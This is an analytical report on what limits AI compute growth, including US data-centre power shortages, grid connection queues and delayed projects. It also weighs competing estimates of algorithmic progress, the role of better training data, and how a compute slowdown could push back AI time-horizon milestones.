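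*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports a calculation by Howden, an insurance broker, that data-centre power has grown 19% a year since 2000 while US grid capacity has grown 2%. Data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth in their power requires about 1% more total capacity a year. At a 12% share, the same growth would require 2.3% a year, which is more than the grid has been adding for all its customers together. Total generation could therefore start to limit data-centre growth around 2030 unless construction speeds up. In EPRI's high scenario, under current policies, companies would have to build gas plants more than twice as fast as they have recently.

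### Getting power to a site

A data-centre developer first has to ask the local utility for a grid connection. Engineers then study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load, and what the utility must add if they can't. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put the wait for a connection at 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data-centre forecasts to investors and technology companies.

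A data centre also needs transformers, which bring the grid's high voltage down to a usable level, and switchgear, which cuts off faulty circuits. Most critical equipment takes more than a year to arrive. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold the output of their main production lines three to four years ahead, and one component of large transformers takes three to five years to arrive. New factories will not help soon. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in Virginia in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028. Buyers therefore pay in advance to hold a place in the queue, which favours the richest companies.

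Queues are long partly because joining one costs little. Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that developers had asked to connect about 474 GW in Texas by August 2026, while the state's record demand is a little over 90 GW. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking connections. The grid operator, ERCOT, halted its first group study of large power users the same day and stopped approving data centres of 75 MW or more to switch on. In September, Abbott also halted their state environmental permits.

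The permits resumed in mid-November, but according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, there was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. Some news stories had reported that the whole freeze was over. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December. Meanwhile, it has sorted the queue, conditionally putting 66 GW in its top tier and 128 GW in a second tier, and excluding 302 GW from the study. The excluded amount is close to the 311 GW that Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed as "phantom" demand in June. Even the top tier equals nearly three quarters of the state's record demand, so removing speculators won't make the rest easy to connect.

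Local opposition adds delay. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026, according to Arshad. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues reasonably argued that moratoria (temporary bans on new building permits) mostly covered places where little was being built. Maine's governor had vetoed a statewide ban, and the state had less than 5 MW planned anyway. That argument is weaker now because New York has since frozen construction of large data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *AI boom could make data centers consume 20% of US electricity*, and Texas is one of the main places where companies want to build.

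### Oracle's site in New Mexico

Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus that Oracle plans to lease in New Mexico, shows that a well-funded project can stall even if it doesn't rely on the grid. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced its history through official filings. The developers planned two on-site gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They ordered a public hearing and received about 7,155 comments. It was also uncertain which turbines the developers could buy, since the application listed two models "depending on availability for purchase".

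In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less. But fuel cells still need gas, and the campus depended on a new pipeline carrying 400,000 dekatherms a day, enough for about 2.4 GW at 50% efficiency. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for first power to 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027.

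In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, a claim that events beyond its control may prevent it from meeting a contract. Oracle wants to delay rent payments if the site misses a planned 2028 launch. It said it was not leaving the project, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. The notice suggests that Oracle takes the risk of missing 2028 seriously, though it is a financial protection and not a forecast. New Mexico's Supreme Court lifted its temporary pauses on the permit proceedings the week before news of the notice broke, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Slides To Early August Levels*.

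### How late was the capacity due in 2026?

In early 2026, Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity due worldwide that year was unlikely to open by the end of the year. Several outlets reported this as a figure for the United States. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) also added cancellations, although Sightline's estimate covered only delays.

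Sightline Climate, which sells data to energy companies such as NextEra and Southern Company, publicised the estimate while launching a newsletter for the power industry. Developers had announced at least 16 GW for 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction, and building usually takes 12–18 months. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was late, and developers pushed back the dates of another 10% of projects. If work hadn't started on the remaining 11 GW, nearly 70% of the announced capacity would probably not be finished in 2026. Sightline's estimated range is lower, which suggests that it doesn't treat its construction count as exact.

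Knuhtsen and colleagues think the count is far too low. They find from satellite images that the two largest hyperscalers alone have more than 5 GW under construction. Their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed over six months by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for leased sites. This account is better documented, but SemiAnalysis was also advertising its own data, and a stable forecast is weaker evidence than data centres that have opened.

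There does not yet seem to be a full count of the data centres that opened in 2026. The property firm CBRE puts capacity in the main US markets at 10.9 GW in the first half of the year, with only 1.4% of it vacant (Vincent, 2026). Capacity under construction fell to 5.99 GW at the end of 2025, then rose to a record. CBRE earns money from leasing data centres, and its figures leave out much of what hyperscalers build for themselves. Among the largest sites, Colossus 2 overtook Prometheus, as Epoch AI had expected.

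Even in Sightline's worst case, developers would add more capacity in 2026 than in 2025. The 16 GW due in 2026 was nearly triple what they built in 2025, according to Latitude Media (2026). If half of it is late, the other 8 GW is still about 40% more than the year before. Some delays have little to do with electricity. At a site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, the developer planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months but took 10 or 11, because suppliers were late and installing the cooling equipment took longer than putting up the building.

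### The projected shortfall for 2028

In September 2026 Morgan Stanley estimated that US data-centre developers would be 32 GW short of power through 2028, or 34% of what they need, according to The Tribune's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure*. *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (Liu, 2026) gives the figures behind the bank's estimate. Developers need 97 GW and are 70 GW short, but on-site gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear projects reduce the gap to about 33 GW.

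In November 2025 the bank expected a gap of 44 GW before workarounds and 13 GW after them, according to Finance.ua's *До 2028 року ШІ та дата-центри спричинять дефіцит 44 ГВт електроенергії*. Its estimate of the gap before workarounds has since risen by 26 GW, but the amount it expects workarounds to cover has risen by only 6 GW, from 31 to 37.

Its assumption about the grid does not look too pessimistic. Subtracting the 70 GW shortfall from 97 GW leaves 27 GW, or 9 GW a year if the figures describe new capacity for 2026–2028. That is more than the 7.1 GW of data-centre capacity that the US grid connected in its record year, according to BloombergNEF figures in the Hindustan Times. The 97 GW is less certain because developers may not carry out their plans. The shortfall is the gap between those plans and supply, so much of it would be projects that open late or never start, and less of it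 would be finished data centres without power.

Morgan Stanley recommends shares in Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google, so it has little reason to exaggerate a problem for those companies, though it also argues that a slower buildout could prolong the investment cycle and support prices. Goldman Sachs is more pessimistic and thinks only half of planned capacity may arrive in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

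### Why delay costs more than electricity

The $35 billion cost of the 1.1 GW New Carlisle data centre comes to $7 billion a year if its owners write it off over five years. Running at full power all year, the site uses 9.6 TWh, which costs about $0.58 billion at an assumed $60 per MWh. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total annual cost by about 8%, from $7.58 billion to $8.16 billion.

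One month of write-offs also comes to $0.58 billion, so a company whose chips are waiting for power can pay double for electricity for a year and break even if the site opens one month sooner. Paying double for the site's whole five-year life costs about as much as five months of delay, which is why companies accept expensive on-site gas. A delay costs less if companies expect it, because they can send the chips to another site or put off buying them.

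According to Liu, Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimates that each quarter of delay to a 1 GW data centre loses about $10 billion in revenue. Huang sells the chips, so he benefits if customers hurry, but even a tenth of his figure is more than the site's annual electricity bill.

Electricity prices matter indirectly, because other customers pay them too. Arshad reports that a Cornell University study found data centres raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Across four US grids, data centres paid for only 38% of the infrastructure their growth required. Households pay part of the rest through their bills, which helps explain the votes against new sites.

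### Can companies work around the grid?

The main argument that power won't seriously limit growth is that companies with this much money at stake will find other ways to get it. About a third of planned US data centres would generate their own electricity, mostly from gas, according to Cleanview research cited in E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Some companies that can't get turbines are converting old aircraft engines into generators, and xAI has installed eight of these in Mississippi. Project Jupiter shows the limits of on-site generation, since a plant still needs equipment, an air permit and a gas supply. Morgan Stanley's 32 GW figure also has on-site generation already subtracted.

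Flexible demand could help existing grids carry more. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so a data centre that cuts its use in those hours can fit onto a grid that is otherwise full. Leaving New Carlisle's chips idle for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, would waste about $70 million of its annual write-off, far less than a month's delay would. EPRI's DCFlex programme is developing this approach, and Texas law now requires some large users to accept cuts. So far there is little sign that flexible demand has shortened connection queues much.

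Developers can also split a training run between sites. Each site trains a copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their updates over fibre-optic links. These links are much slower than those inside a building, so the method works best when the sites can exchange updates less often. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. A run that needs 4 GW could use four 1 GW sites, which makes the power connection at any single site much less of an obstacle but does not reduce the total electricity required. Serving users is even easier to spread out, since different data centres can answer different requests.

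Morgan Stanley doesn't see building data centres abroad as a solution to the US power shortfall, because Europe is short of power and slow to grant permits and the Middle East is politically risky. The bank does expect 14 GW of American hyperscalers' demand to move to Asia by 2030, and it cut its estimate of the US share of world computing capacity from 60% to 55%, according to The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley cuts US global computing share forecast to 55 pc*. But other revisions cancelled out the effect of that cut, so its estimate of the US shortfall stayed the same. Nvidia plans 2 GW in Australia by 2027. Google has had to halt work on two data centres in Finland after local protests, The Week reports.

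These workarounds seem to have kept most of the largest projects moving in 2026. They are less likely to be enough in 2028, when companies will need far more power and the easiest sites will be gone. Large companies with good credit are getting power first, according to Morgan Stanley, so a shortage should hurt the leading laboratories less than smaller developers. The leading laboratories can still be affected, though, since Project Jupiter is part of Stargate, the programme that builds data centres for OpenAI.

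### What a one-year delay does to compute growth

Better chips reduce the effect of a power shortage. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every 10 months (2.3x a year), while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven (3.3x a year). Computing capacity per watt has therefore improved by about 1.4x a year. At that rate, additions of power must grow about 1.8x a year for additions of computing capacity to keep growing 2.5x a year.

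That may be hard to sustain until 2030. Suppose AI uses 40 GW of the 136 GW that Morgan Stanley expects worldwide at the end of 2026, and takes all of the 180 GW that developers add by 2030. Its power use would grow 5.5-fold in four years, or 1.5x a year. With chips improving 1.4x a year, AI computing capacity would grow about 2.1x a year.

A delay behaves differently from a lasting shortage. In the previous section's example, the world has 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and adds 83 million in 2027 and 207 million in 2028. Now suppose that, from 2027 on, part of each year's additions starts work a year late:

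| Share of additions delayed by a year | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 | Capacity below the original path | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6x | 2.5x | – | – |
| 15% | 2.3x | 2.5x | 9% | about 1 month |
| 30% | 2.1x | 2.5x | 18% | 2–3 months |
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.5x | 30% | nearly 5 months |

If 30% of the pipeline arrives a year late, capacity growth falls sharply in the first year and then recovers, because the late capacity from one year arrives in the next. Capacity stays only two or three months behind the original path, and the gap doesn't widen.

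Morgan Stanley now expects a smaller delay. After the November elections, the bank estimated that about 5 GW of US capacity would slip from 2028 to 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). If US developers need 32 GW in 2028, a third of the bank's 97 GW, and the US accounts for 55% of the world total, the slip affects about 9% of world additions. World computing capacity at the end of 2028 would then be 5% lower, equivalent to about three weeks of growth.

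The bank's 32 GW shortfall would slow growth more if developers never made it up. It would remove 34% of US additions from 2026 to 2028, or about 19% of the world's, and cut average growth over those three years from 2.6x to 2.4x a year. Delays alone can also slow growth for longer if they keep getting worse. If the share of additions arriving a year late rises by 10 percentage points every year, computing capacity grows about 2.3x a year instead of 2.5x for as long as that continues.

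## How much progress comes from better algorithms?

Training compute can grow only as fast as companies get chips and the power to run them. Algorithmic efficiency can improve without more of either, but researchers can't count it the way Epoch AI counts chips. They have to infer it from the progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. Their estimates range from about 1.6x to 60x a year, partly because the evidence is poor and partly because researchers use the same name for different measures.

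### The part that compute doesn't explain

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the ECI, on a scale where the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They first needed to know how much capability extra compute buys when nothing else changes. Meta's Llama models are useful for this, because each generation comes in several sizes that share the same training methods and data. Differences in score within a generation should therefore come from compute alone. Ho and colleagues fitted the line

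$$C = k \ln T + b$$

where *C* is a model's capability, *T* its training compute and *b* the quality of its algorithms. The average slope, *k*, was 0.168.

Frontier models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. If compute grows 5x a year, it should supply 0.27 units (0.168 × ln 5). In the fit, better algorithms account for about another 0.30 units. Getting those 0.30 units from compute alone would take about 6x as much compute (e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>), so algorithmic efficiency grew about 6x a year.

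That figure depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 models give a *k* of 0.20 and efficiency growth of 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20x. A smaller *k* raises the estimate because compute then explains less of the progress, and matching the rest takes more compute. Allowing for statistical error too, the range is 1x to 50x a year.

The remainder includes everything other than training compute, such as better training data, longer thinking before an answer, and tuning to popular benchmarks. It also includes errors in the compute figures, which for the leading models are mostly estimated by outsiders. Compute and algorithms have also improved together for most of the past decade, so there are few periods in which the effect of either can be seen separately.

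Some statistical models also assume that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, lead author of the Rosetta Stone paper, concedes that this is clearly false. He cites an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that, once this assumption is corrected, progress could be up to nine times slower than Ho had previously estimated.

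### Estimates from 1.6x to 60x a year

Many forecasts take their "3x a year" from that earlier estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text in standard collections. It fitted an equation in which a model's error falls with its size, amount of training data and publication date. The compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months (95% interval of 5 to 14 months), so algorithmic efficiency grew about 2.8x a year.

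This estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Too little public data exists to measure a trend in post-training. Anthropic has informally suggested 3x a year for that stage, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by 3x for pretraining gives 9x, close to Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Ho made that guess in February 2026 and says it might change from day to day.

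Several other estimates are close to 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of 3x based on the prices of open models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Amodei didn't publish a method and the second estimate measures the price of running a model rather than the compute needed to train one.

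The highest estimate is for catching up with models that already exist. It comes from Scher (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate the yearly fall in the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each capability level. The median across levels was 16x a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was nearly 60x.

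Results for individual levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high figures. Scher removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44x and left the median at 16x. Shah then withdrew that objection. He still thinks results this scattered suggest the method is unreliable, but he agrees that 3x is too low for catching up.

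Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. But someone has to train the larger model first. A forecaster can use Scher's 16x or more to estimate when rivals will match today's best model, but putting that figure into *E* = *T* × *A* to predict how good the best model will be would greatly overstate progress.

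Two experiments with small models give much lower figures. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, added up the effects of known innovations and got 2.1x a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using public methods and data from successive years and measured 1.57x. Both leave out some improvements, so they should underestimate the total.

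| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public pretraining methods and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 1.49–1.65x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known pretraining innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.8–5.3x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models, mostly pretraining | 6x | 1–50x |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10x | 2–50x |
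| Scher | Catching up, all training | 16–60x | 2–200x |

For forecasts of frontier models, 3x to 10x a year seems the most reasonable range for algorithmic progress. The lower figure leaves out post-training, and the higher one is the judgement of one researcher, who also led both papers by Ho and colleagues. Direct comparisons between models suggest the lower half of this range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From comparisons like this, Epoch AI estimates growth of 2x to 5x a year.

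### How the estimate changes compute's share

If training compute grows 5x a year, its share of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale is ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln *a*), where *a* is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency:

| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Share from compute | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 70% | 30% |
| 3x | 15x | 59% | 41% |
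| 6x | 30x | 47% | 53% |
| 10x | 50x | 41% | 59% |
| 20x | 100x | 35% | 65% |

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that compute and better software each account for half of recent progress. Compute is growing 5x a year, so this implies that software efficiency is also growing 5x a year, which is well within the plausible range.

A higher estimate of efficiency growth doesn't by itself bring a forecast date closer, because the ECI has risen 14 points a year either way. Each doubling of effective compute added about 3.6 points if effective compute grew 15x a year, but only 2.5 if it grew 50x. The two estimates give the same forecast as long as compute and algorithmic efficiency keep growing at their old rates, and different forecasts once either rate changes. If efficiency grows 10x a year, the forecast depends less on data centres and more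 on whether researchers can keep finding improvements.

### A few large improvements and many small ones

One way to define a breakthrough is as a single change worth at least a year of average algorithmic progress. At an average rate of 3x a year, three changes since 2017 meet this definition or come close.

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. It replaced LSTM networks, which process text one word at a time and keep a running summary. A transformer can use every earlier word directly, and during training it processes a whole passage at once. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the change was equivalent to using 7.2x as much compute (95% interval 3.3x to 46x), or to nearly two years of progress.

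Compute-optimal training, which balances model size against the amount of training text, followed in 2022. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens of text, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had recommended using most of any increase in compute to make models larger. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with 100x the compute should train a model 10x as large on 10x as much text. For the largest models, this reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of two to four.

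Reasoning models arrived with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. According to an estimate that Epoch AI cites, early reasoning models matched older methods on science and mathematics tests with about a tenth of the training compute. Part of that saving is compute moved from training to use, since these models need much more compute to answer each question.

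Most other changes save far less training compute, and some save none. Multi-query attention, for example, makes models cheaper to run but has a training gain of 1x, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, tested some of these smaller changes in ablation experiments. They took a small modern transformer, swapped one component for an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. They tested the activation functions, the way the model encodes word order, the normalisation of its internal values, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's numbers during training). Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

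The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual efficiency gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, gives 21.7x, but a transformer with all the improvements was only 7.9x as efficient as the LSTM. Combining the gains that separate papers claim will therefore overstate progress.

Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other studies for three things they hadn't tested: mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), better data, and better ways of splitting text into tokens. That raised the total to about 76x. The trend that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 implies about 22,000x over nine years, about 290 times as much.

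### Gains that depend on scale

Most of the missing gain may come from improvements that grow with training compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and compared how their errors fell as compute rose. The transformer needed 7.9x less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error and 29x less to reach a lower one. Removing the four main changes to the transformer since 2017 made almost no difference to how quickly error fell with compute, so those changes seem to help equally at every size.

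If each design's avoidable error falls as a power of compute, with exponents $\alpha_L$ for the LSTM and $\alpha_T$ for the transformer, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM trained with compute *T* grows as

$$T^{\,1-\alpha_L/\alpha_T}$$

A steeper slope for the transformer makes this exponent positive. Their extrapolation implies that the advantage roughly doubles for every tenfold increase in compute.

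At the compute used for notable models in 2023, about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would increase compute efficiency 352x. Compute-optimal training contributes a further 3.7x and everything else 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, and the first two changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The earlier estimate is 6.5x larger, a difference that data, tokenisers and untested innovations could explain.

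This also makes the growth rate depend on the model chosen for comparison. Suppose a laboratory trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without adopting any new ideas. Its algorithmic efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at 2x relative to an ordinary transformer. Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising for years without new discoveries, because companies are buying more compute.

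Part of the progress credited to algorithms in the accounting above may therefore depend on compute, and would slow if compute growth slowed. Such improvements are also hard to discover with small experiments, which matters for automated research.

The direction of this finding is more convincing than its size. The experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and fewer for the LSTMs, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated by at least four orders of magnitude. Epoch AI reported that an earlier version of the paper, extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, gave a gain of more than 20,000x. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the two large changes still account for most of the gain even if the difference between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller.

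### Breakthroughs in the capability trend

Algorithmic breakthroughs are more likely to appear as a steeper trend than as a sudden jump. If effective compute already grows 15x to 50x a year, a 10x gain equals only seven to ten months of normal progress. Laboratories also adopt new methods at different times, and the benefit of a scale-dependent method like the transformer keeps growing for years.

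The data are roughly consistent with this. In 2024, Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, stood out, and they did not consider this strong evidence of a large speed-up.

Their 2025 paper found a clearer change, with the pace rising from 0.35 units of capability a year to 0.69 in April 2024. That was five months before o1 was released, so either the method dated the change too early or something else had already started to speed up progress. In simulations, the same method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported a change in 38% of the simulations that had none.

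Nobody has shown that they can predict individual breakthroughs. Extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because every model that advanced the frontier in that period was a reasoning model. The best available guide may be how often breakthroughs have happened. There have been three in about seven years, which suggests one every two or three years, though three cases are very few. A smooth trend fitted to past progress already includes breakthroughs at that rate, so it would be too optimistic if none came for five years, even if small improvements continued steadily. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that small improvements contributed 2.6x over eleven years, or about 9% a year, excluding gains from better data.

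### Is it mostly better data?

If algorithmic efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. Both are transformers, and their designs don't look different enough to explain a gap that large. Efficiency gains that depend on scale may explain some of it, but capabilities also rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI considers better data a more likely explanation for that rise.

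Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for most of the progress that compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter the text heavily, generate more of it with other models and choose it to suit the tasks they care about. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell data to the laboratories, each had revenue of around $1 billion. He thinks an old model like Llama 2 probably still contains more information about obscure forum posts and internet spam than the newer Qwen3, but no benchmark tests for that. If so, some of the measured gain comes from training models less on material that benchmarks don't cover.

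Spending is weak evidence, since companies may spend a lot on things that help little. Patel and Han tested the claim more directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

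Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipe as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But multiplying the two gains, 12.0x and 3.7x, gives 44x, while Patel and Han's joint figure of 1.57x a year compounds to only 15x over six years. The gains seem to overlap considerably when expressed as compute, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

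The result supports Millidge's view for small models but may not hold for large ones. A small model can store little of its training data, so useless text does more harm. Patel and Han suggest that large models can tolerate a larger amount of mediocre text, and that filtering too strictly leaves so little text that developers must repeat it dozens of times, which works worse. They also argue that many changes to model design matter because they keep very large training runs stable and affordable, which their experiment could not measure. Epoch AI adds that some studies find rapid progress even after trying to exclude models trained on other models' outputs.

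Better data is probably the largest single source of efficiency gains at small scale and an important one at the frontier. Nobody has published a similar experiment near frontier scale, so it is unknown whether better data accounts for most of the gains there.

### Will data run short?

If progress depends on data, running out of good text would slow it. Under the Chinchilla rule, the text needed grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows 5x a year, text must grow about 2.2x a year. A training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, which Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, would need 20 times as much text as Grok 4's. According to Patel and Han, developers train models on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the rule suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At a fixed compute budget, that multiplies the text required by up to ten.

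People don't write 2.2x more each year, and better filtering can't make up the difference indefinitely because it selects from the same web pages. One forum post, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, which introduced the Millidge essay of the same title, predicts that data will run out between 2028 and 2031 and that progress will then slow.

Developers have two main ways around this. They can use models to write new training text, as the laboratories already do on a large scale. Patel and Han did not test how well such text works, and they consider this a crucial open question. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, which avoids part of the problem because the model produces its own attempts and needs only suitable tasks and a way to check the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for this kind of training.

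The shortage is then of good training tasks rather than text. Mathematics and programming supply plenty of problems that a computer can mark, but most jobs don't. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration but not stop it. AI research may be less affected by these shortages than most work. Patel and Han credit the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that many past data improvements are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training models on different data and keeping whatever works.

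## What would slower growth in computing do to AI capabilities?

If a shortage of chips, money or electricity slows the growth of training compute, effective compute will grow more slowly too. Algorithmic progress could also slow, reducing that growth further, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecast on this link. In the paper's model, METR's time horizon grows at a rate proportional to the growth of a laboratory's R&D compute (training compute plus experiment compute), so halving the growth rate of R&D compute eventually halves that of the time horizon.

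### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

The first equation makes the time horizon, *Y*, depend only on effective compute:

$$Y = F(A \times T)$$

As before, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. The second equation comes from the economist Charles Jones's model of how research produces ideas. With *X* for experiment compute,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} X^{\lambda}$$

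A larger $\lambda$ means that extra experiments speed up research more. A larger $\beta$ means that the difficulty of finding new improvements rises faster as algorithms get better.

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $X^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If *X* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles where the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. If *A* grew any faster, the bottom would outgrow the top and progress would slow down. Writing *g* for a growth rate on a logarithmic scale, this gives

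$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_X$$

Ho and Whitfill estimate $\lambda/\beta$ at about 0.95 for OpenAI. If experiment compute grows 4x a year, algorithmic efficiency should therefore grow about 3.7x a year (4<sup>0.95</sup>).

The last step assumes that training and experiments each take a fixed share of R&D compute, so both grow at its rate, *g*. If $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute, then

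$$g_Y = \varepsilon \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

The growth rates of the time horizon and R&D compute are proportional only if $\varepsilon$ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it did between 2019 and 2025 because both quantities grew at steady rates over that period, with the time horizon doubling about every seven months.

Whitfill and colleagues also checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for larger models having too little training text for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families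 and the line flattens slightly at the top.

### How long the delays could be

The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at their past rate and that spending after 2030 keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

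With the slowdown in compute growth, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would arrive about two years later than the old trend implies. A one-month horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029 at 50% reliability, and seven years late at 80%. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before compute growth slows. Without a slowdown, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% makes much less difference. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post from METR, it moves the forecast by a few months on the recent trend and by about a year on the long-run trend.

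The delays get longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When Whitfill and colleagues let $\varepsilon$ fall as compute rises, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

The projected dates are already too late. From GPT-5's level in August 2025, a doubling every seven months would have brought models to a 16-hour time horizon in spring 2027. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached it about a year sooner. If models reach a one-month horizon before compute growth slows, the four-year delay to that milestone disappears, and the slowdown affects only harder milestones.

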